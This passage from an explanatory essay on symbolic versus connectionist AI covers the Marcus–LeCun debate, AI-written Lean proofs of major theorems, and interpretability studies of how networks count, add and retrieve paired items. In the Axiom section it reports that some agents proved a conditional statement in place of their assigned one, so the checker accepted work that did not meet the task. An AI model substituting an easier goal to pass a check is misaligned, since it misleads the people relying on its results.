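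In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that critics including LeCun had misread him. He said he had never denied that symbol manipulation might be learned, but had only thought it unlikely. He also argued that a network that learns to manipulate symbols is a hybrid because of how it works, regardless of how it arose: "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He gave two reasons for building in some structure. Infants extend abstract patterns to new examples long before they learn algebra, and built-in structure can make learning more efficient. LeCun's own best-known networks learn to recognise images faster because their design makes them look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture.

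Marcus sorted systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages; those that can acquire it through suitable training; and those that cannot. He placed the networks of 2022 in the third group, noting that Google's Minerva still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He also rejected the argument that neural networks will overcome this hurdle because they overcame earlier ones, since past successes do not guarantee the next.

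Evidence since then has favoured Browning and LeCun on what networks can learn. Llama3-70B and Li and Webb's much smaller networks learned symbol-like markers that nobody had built in. In October 2026, seven specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. This evidence has less bearing on Marcus's argument from infants, because language models learn from far more words than any infant hears.

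Marcus's position has held up better on how to build useful systems. Marra and colleagues describe solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as already central to the development of leading models, both in training and in use. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) lists systems in which a language model translates a problem for a solver, and others in which it generates candidates for a reliable program to check. These systems need not have the bottleneck that Browning and LeCun feared, because the model can reason in any form before it calls the symbolic tool.

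### Networks that write proofs and a program that checks them

The most impressive example is now in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its rules are far richer than the two in the derivation about rain and a cancelled match, but they also depend only on form, so Lean is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense.

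In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI to produce a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic parts of finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the Lean version took 24 days to produce and has about 43.1 million lines of code.

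The work divided as follows, on the account of the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026):

| Who or what | Work |
|---|---|
| Axiom's engineers and mathematicians | Laid out a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, coordinated the agents, and dealt with the main obstacles |
| Dozens of AI agents | Claimed tasks, split up theorems, searched for existing results, wrote proofs and reviewed statements |
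| Lean | Checked each logical step |

Early on, some agents that had to prove a statement A instead proved "if B, then A" without proving B. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid, though they proved a different statement. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. On 13 October the agents finished only one task because the remaining problems were too large. To make progress, the agents needed smaller tasks and had to explain how the pieces would combine into the result the project needed.

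The agents also found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper by John Walter. The theorem that the paper supported was still true, but this part of the proof had to be replaced. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and an idea that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested how to do it. The agents then formulated and proved a new theorem to complete the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that did not need the new theorem. People therefore provided much of the project's mathematical direction.

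People contributed less to a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of agents running Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote it in 11 days, with mathematical guidance limited to occasional remarks about what to prioritise. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. This map was another symbolic part of the system, but its role was to organise the work rather than supply logic.

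A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof. For the real theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main library.

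### What the proofs show about the network

A checker can make an unreliable source of ideas reliable. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, a network suggests a correct step one time in ten, and every correct step leads towards the goal. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 1 in 10²⁰. If a checker rejects each wrong step immediately, the network needs only about 200 suggestions on average. The finished proof would be correct either way, so it is weak evidence of how precise the network is.

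This cannot fully explain the results of 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Xena's count fewer than half came with Lean code. The networks evidently can find proofs without Lean certifying every step, although three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker catches. Lean may still have helped to train the networks, and Anthropic thinks that Claude finds new results more easily when it can test partial proofs in Lean.

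The networks are good at finding proofs, so they must respond to mathematical structure in some way. They might use an internal symbol system, approximate codes for fillers and roles, geometric methods like the one for adding on a dial, or thousands of competing rules of thumb. We can't tell which from the reasoning they write. An Anthropic document records that Claude, while working on Fermat's theorem, checked that a point lay on a curve by writing out both sides of the equation, 81 + 9 = 90 and 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. Claude manipulated symbols on the page, but its internal method may have been different, as it was when Claude added 36 and 59 and described carrying the 1. A network and Lean together form a hybrid system, but this doesn't imply that the network contains a proof checker, just as using Lean doesn't imply that a mathematician's brain contains one.

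### Building a hybrid and describing something as one

Engineers can tell from a system's design whether it was built as a hybrid. Deciding whether a mechanism is best described as partly symbolic and partly connectionist requires knowing how it works, and the answer may be different. The digit reader with a calculator attached was built as a hybrid, even if nothing symbolic happens inside its network. Llama3-70B was built as a single network, but the best explanation of what it does may need both variables and vectors.

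Marcus defines a hybrid as any system that uses both symbols and networks, which does not separate these two questions. He can therefore count a network that has learned to use symbols as a success for hybrids, although Browning and LeCun could count the same network as a success for learning without a built-in symbolic part. They dismissed as "semantics" the suggestion that networks are already hybrids because they run on ordinary computer code. Their dismissal seems right, because the same code would run a network that adds on a circle and one that has memorised the answers.

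The distinction also affects which experiments are possible. AlphaGo's networks and search are separate, so researchers can switch off the search and measure how well the networks play alone. This can provide evidence about which part gives AlphaGo its power, a debate that Goel complains produces "much heat but little insight". Researchers can also remove Lean from a prover and count the errors. To experiment inside the prover's network, they first have to find its parts. They could start by changing how the network represents a single assumption, say from "P → R" to "P → S", and checking whether its next step changes from R to S while the rest of the proof stays the same.

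## Descriptions that mix symbolic and connectionist elements

A hybrid description explains one mechanism in both symbolic and connectionist terms. It might name symbolic variables but describe the operations on them as vector arithmetic. It might apply different simple models to different inputs, or use symbols that are only partly present.

A hybrid description is useful only if the symbols and the continuous quantities each explain something that the other leaves out. Finding continuous quantities inside a device is not enough to justify one. The voltages in a pocket calculator vary continuously, but as long as the calculator works, nobody needs to know them to predict its answers.

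### Counting without numerals

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to match quantities. (McClelland had co-designed the 1986 past-tense network.) A network receives 1 to 20 copies of a token D, then a token T, and must output the same number of Rs and stop. The task contains no numerals. Psychologists have given a similar task to people whose language has no explicit number words.

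A short program can do this with two variables. A count goes up by one for each D and down by one for each R, and a phase records whether T has appeared yet. The program stops when the count returns to zero.

Some of the networks were recurrent: they read one token at a time and carried a single vector forward. In one, the vector moved in steps along a line as the network read the Ds, jumped sideways at T, and moved back along a parallel line as the network wrote the Rs. In an idealised version with a two-number vector, the vector starts at (0, 0), each D adds (2, 1), T adds (−1, 2), and each R subtracts (2, 1). Three Ds lead to (6, 3), T leads to (5, 5), and three Rs lead to (−1, 2), where the network stops. Adding (4, 2) just after T would raise the count from 3 to 5, so the network would write five Rs.

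The researchers replaced the count in real networks with its value from another run, then checked whether the network wrote the new number of Rs. The results fitted the program with one count better than a rival program that counts the Ds and the Rs separately. In one network, swapping only the two units whose activity most closely followed the count worked just 40 per cent of the time. The count is therefore spread over more than those two units, although it acts as a single variable.

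Swapping one count for another worked less often when the counts were large or far apart, and the success rate fell fairly smoothly. With an ordinary program variable, replacing 3 with 17 would work as well as replacing 3 with 4. Grant and colleagues call variables that behave this way "graded". They compare the pattern with human performance, which also gets worse with larger numbers. The comparison is weaker for distance, because people find close numbers harder to compare, while the swaps failed more often for distant ones.

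A hybrid description would use the program to explain when the network stops and the positions along the line to explain which swaps fail. However, the second part may not describe the network. The mapping the researchers used to find the count was trained on more examples with small numbers, so it may have been less accurate for large ones. The networks themselves got more than 99 per cent of ordinary sequences right.

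Shallow transformers solved the same task without keeping a running count. At each step they went back over the text, in effect scored each D as +1 and each R as −1, and added up the scores. A running-count description would predict their answers but not the effects of a swap.

The vector arithmetic in the recurrent networks still carries out simple symbolic steps, adding one and subtracting one, but in the network that adds on a dial, the steps between input and output have no symbolic counterpart. Smolensky's *Symbolic functions from neural computation* describes a research programme based on this possibility, that neural computation can produce functions defined over symbols without itself being symbolic.

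### Different models for different inputs

A network may also fit one symbolic model on some inputs and a different one on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used swaps at each layer to test whether some part of the activity held one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the total.

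Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, most of these hypotheses worked for some swaps and failed for others. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the sums of the other pairs, probably because a transformer processing the second number can attend to the first but not to the third.

To find where a partly successful hypothesis holds, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs within which every swap worked. Pîslar and colleagues later thought this method too rigid, because it counts a single failed swap as total failure. They instead divide the inputs among several models and choose how accurate each model must be on its share.

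Any inputs left over go to a trivial model, on which the part already holds the final answer. The trivial model is always accurate, but it explains nothing about how the network got the answer. The researchers therefore also measure the strength of a description:

strength = inputs assigned to a non-trivial model / all inputs.

If "add the first two numbers first" covers 600 of the 1,000 possible sums, "add the last two first" covers another 250, and the trivial model covers the remaining 150, the strength is 0.85. Requiring more accuracy usually leaves more inputs to the trivial model, which lowers the strength.

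Combining models helped most when the researchers required high accuracy. A second task was to work out whether short logical expressions were true. When every swap had to work, no single model covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, but one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When the researchers required only 80 per cent accuracy, single models already covered all the inputs.

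Some of this gain comes from the procedure, which starts with the inputs that the best single model can cover and then tries other models on the rest. A combination can therefore never cover less than its best member, so only the size of the gain is evidence. The procedure also uses the results of the swaps to assign inputs to models, and it produces a list of inputs for each model but no general rule for assigning them. Such a list can show that a network is in different states for different inputs, but someone with a new input would not know which model to use.

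Each model in the combination is symbolic. The connectionist element is the gradual change from layer to layer, which happens at different points for different inputs. To explain this change, researchers would need to find out why the network combines two numbers earlier in one sum than in another.

### Symbols that are partly present

In an ordinary symbol system, a position in a structure holds one symbol or none. *Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems* (Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis, 2014) proposes a framework in which a position can hold a weighted blend of several symbols. A t with an activity of 0.5, for example, is always present but has half the usual effect.

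The framework chooses between possible outputs by their harmony, a score for how well formed they are. *Harmonic Grammar in a DisCo Model of Meaning* (2016) gives a minimal example with two rules: the whole must be a sentence, and a sentence must be a noun followed by a verb. "John runs" obeys both rules and scores 2, while "runs John" obeys only the first and scores 1.

In *Gradient Symbolic Representations in Grammar*, Smolensky and Goldrick apply blends to a long-running dispute about French. Speakers pronounce the final t of *petit* ("little") in *petit ami* ("little friend") but not in *petit copain*, which means the same. Many linguists hold that the t belongs to the end of *petit* but is somehow weak. Others hold that it belongs to the start of the next word, so that *ami* has the variants *tami*, *zami* and *nami*. Young French children do use these variants, often in the wrong places.

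Smolensky and Goldrick propose that both sides are partly right. In their analysis, *petit* ends in a t with activity 0.5, and *ami* begins with a blend of t, z and n, each with activity 0.3. If the two ts merge, their combined activity is 0.8. A spoken t needs an activity of 1, and each unit that the speaker has to add costs 10 points, while each unit already present in the words earns 2 points if the speaker pronounces it. Smaller rules take off 0.9 for a syllable that begins with a vowel and 0.7 for merging two consonants, and add 1 if the first consonant of *ami* begins a syllable. The possible pronunciations of *petit ami* then score as follows:

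| Pronunciation | Cost of added activity | Reward for activity used | Smaller rules | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No t | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| t from both words | −2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| t from *petit* alone | −5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The merged t has the highest score, so speakers pronounce it. *Copain* contributes no t, so pronouncing one in *petit copain* would score −3.1, while leaving it out scores 1. The feminine *petite* ends in a t with activity 1, which is strong enough to be pronounced even before a consonant, as in *petite copine*.

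The blend also explains a pattern in mistakes. In one reading study, French students inserted the wrong consonant between words 81 times, and it was always z, t or n. These consonants are already weakly present at the start of words like *ami*, so pronouncing them incurs a smaller penalty than pronouncing any other consonant. If the consonant belonged only to the end of the first word, we would not expect the mistakes to be limited to these three.

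Speech normally contains whole consonants, so something has to turn blends into discrete symbols. The framework does this by adding a second score that penalises blends. *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics* (2018) uses a version in which discrete states score 0 and states far from any discrete state score below 0. The weight on this score, q, can rise over time. If a blend scores 2 for grammar and −1 for discreteness, and a discrete alternative scores 1 for grammar and 0 for discreteness, the blend has the higher total while q is below 1, and the discrete alternative has the higher total once q exceeds 1.

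Cho, Goldrick and Smolensky, in *Incremental parsing in a continuous dynamical system*, used this idea to model reading one word at a time. Their language has four sentences: AB, AC, DB and DC. After reading A, the system should keep both AB and AC open but rule out DB and DC. When q rose at the right speed, the system held a blend of AB and AC, then nearly always chose correctly when the second word arrived. When q rose too fast, the system sometimes settled on AC before it read B. When q rose too slowly, it lost track of the first word and sometimes chose DB.

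People make both kinds of mistake. Readers of "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually take "raced" as the main verb too soon. In "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", they are drawn to reading "the player tossed a frisbee" as a separate clause, although the start of the sentence rules that out. A single quantity in the model, the speed at which q rises, can produce both mistakes, which counts in the model's favour. But the researchers wrote the grammar into the system, so the model shows what a network with graded symbols could do and isn't evidence of what networks learn.

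### How language models retrieve paired items

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence for a hybrid description of trained networks. They gave language models lists of pairs, such as people and what they love, and asked about one pair. Earlier researchers had concluded that models answer by position. To say what Ann loves, a model would identify Ann's pair as the second pair and then retrieve the item from the second pair.

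Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected two further mechanisms. A model might search by content, looking for the item stored with "Ann". Or it might already have a direct pointer to the answer, which it then follows to the right word. To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
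| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They then took the activity at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the first text. The model should answer "jam" if this activity means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", "pie" if it points directly to "pie", and still "tea" if it carries no relevant information.

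In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it determined only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it indicated, so the positional signal seems imprecise there. Content and direct pointers, by contrast, favour a single group.

Whether the model relies more on content or on a direct pointer depends on the position of the item it has to supply within a group. It mostly uses content to supply the last item and a direct pointer to supply the first. The difference arises because, in a transformer, the vector at each word can include information only from that word and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" cannot include information about tea. A model therefore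 cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector includes "tea", and needs another way to find it.

A direct pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which did not appear in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they inserted the activity from just before retrieval, which is what one would expect if that activity was a pointer with nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they inserted activity from the next layer, after retrieval.

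They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. It gives each group i a score:

score = w × bell(i, p) + c (if i = l) + d (if i = r)

p, l and r are the groups selected by position, content and pointer. The bell-shaped curve is highest at p and gets wider towards the middle of the list. The researchers fitted the weights w, c and d to the model's behaviour. Suppose position gives 3 points to group 10 and 2 points to each of its neighbours, and content gives 2 points to group 11. Group 11 then wins by 4 points to 3, although position favours group 10. In normal use all three signals select the same group, and content and pointer, which are more precise, make up for the imprecision of position.

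To test the formula, the researchers compared its predicted probabilities with those of one Gemma model after a swap. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical:

| Description | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with position blurred | 0.95 |
| All three, with position exact | 0.85 |
| Content and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
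| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The exact positional rule did worse than treating every group as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one group and is often wrong. Replacing the blurred position with an exact one also lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.85. These figures measure similarity to average probabilities over 150 swaps, not the share of individual answers that the formula gets right.

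The same pattern of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences between the pairs, the pattern stayed much the same as the text grew about tenfold, but in much longer texts content had less influence and information about position became less precise. The researchers suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

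This description is hybrid in a strong sense. A position in a list, a word to search for and a pointer to follow are all familiar parts of computer programs, but a program would normally use only one of them. The language model adds all three together with different strengths, and one of them spreads over several neighbouring groups.

### Whether a mixture can fit anything

The more parts a description has, the easier it is to fit, so a good fit may be weak evidence of how the network works. Grant and colleagues had this problem with a version of the counting task that used the same token for both halves. When they required the program's variables to lie at right angles to one another in the network's activity, the fit was poor. When they dropped this requirement, swaps matched the one-count program more than 95 per cent of the time, but they matched the two-count program equally well. A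 third program fitted less well, at 72 to 89 per cent, so the looser method does not make every program fit well. But they could not use it to determine which of the other two programs the network used.

Smolensky and Goldrick raise the same worry about their account of French. They chose the consonants' activities and at least eight weights by hand to fit the data. They reply that the account still rules out some patterns. For instance, a speaker who pronounces a weak consonant in some context must also pronounce any stronger consonant there. I agree that this is a restriction, but the best test would be whether the account predicts the pronunciation of words that weren't used to set the weights.

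The retrieval formula does better on this point. By my count, it has 44 adjustable numbers for lists of 20 groups, which give 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to 70 per cent of these combinations and tested it on held-out ones. Each group also appeared in the fitting data, so this tested the formula on new combinations but not on new positions. A harder test would be to fit the formula to one task and use it unchanged on another.

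### Where the symbols end

Another objection is that the border researchers draw between symbols and continuous quantities is arbitrary. Di Pietro and Viviani (2026), in *Beyond discretization*, argue that psychologists often mistake convenient categories for real divisions in the mind, and that cognitive science should assume continuity unless there is reason not to. The GPT-2 model that adds three numbers supports their caution, because it doesn't switch from representing separate numbers to representing sums at any one layer.

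But a border is not arbitrary if moving it makes predictions worse. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues treated position as exact, like the other two signals, their formula became noticeably less accurate. Content and pointers did produce sharp peaks at single groups. The data in this case favour a description with both sharp and blurred parts, although continuity is a reasonable starting assumption.

Another option is to keep the account of the network purely connectionist and build a separate, transparent system that explains the network's decisions by approximating its outputs. This avoids the need to find symbols inside the network, and it lets engineers change the explainer without touching the network. It may be better for a bank customer who wants to know why a network rejected a loan application. But an explainer that matches only outputs can misdescribe how the network works, as happened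 with the rule for the network that could not add two nines. A researcher could not learn from it that inserting activity from a question about Ann might make a model answer "jam".

### What a hybrid description has to achieve

A hybrid description should predict behaviour on new inputs better than a purely symbolic or purely connectionist description of similar length. The retrieval formula easily outperformed the exact positional rule, but that rule was a weak alternative. A stronger symbolic alternative might use position at the ends of the list and content or pointers in the middle. A connectionist alternative might be a small network fitted to the same data without any named mechanisms. If either predicted the answers as well as the retrieval formula, the case for mixing symbolic and connectionist elements would be weaker.

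A mixed description should also let researchers change one part at a time. In their main experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the end of the text, so the positional, content and pointer signals all changed together. The answers show that the vector carries different kinds of information, but not that each kind can be changed separately. If it can, shifting only the positional signal from group 10 to group 11 should raise the probabilities of group 11 and its neighbours while leaving the content and pointer peaks where they were. McCoy and colleagues came closer to this standard when they edited GPT-OSS, because they changed one word or role and usually got the predicted answer.

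Finally, the mixture should need fewer assumptions than the alternatives. A symbolic account could describe the blur in position by listing how often each of 20 positions leads to each of 20 answers, which takes 400 numbers. The bell-shaped curve takes only four, one for its strength and three for how its width changes along the list. In other cases a pure account is shorter. If every step of a counting network were exact, the program with a count and a phase would predict everything the network did. For the network that adds on a dial, the circles are enough, and a rule about subtracting 12 would only lengthen the explanation.
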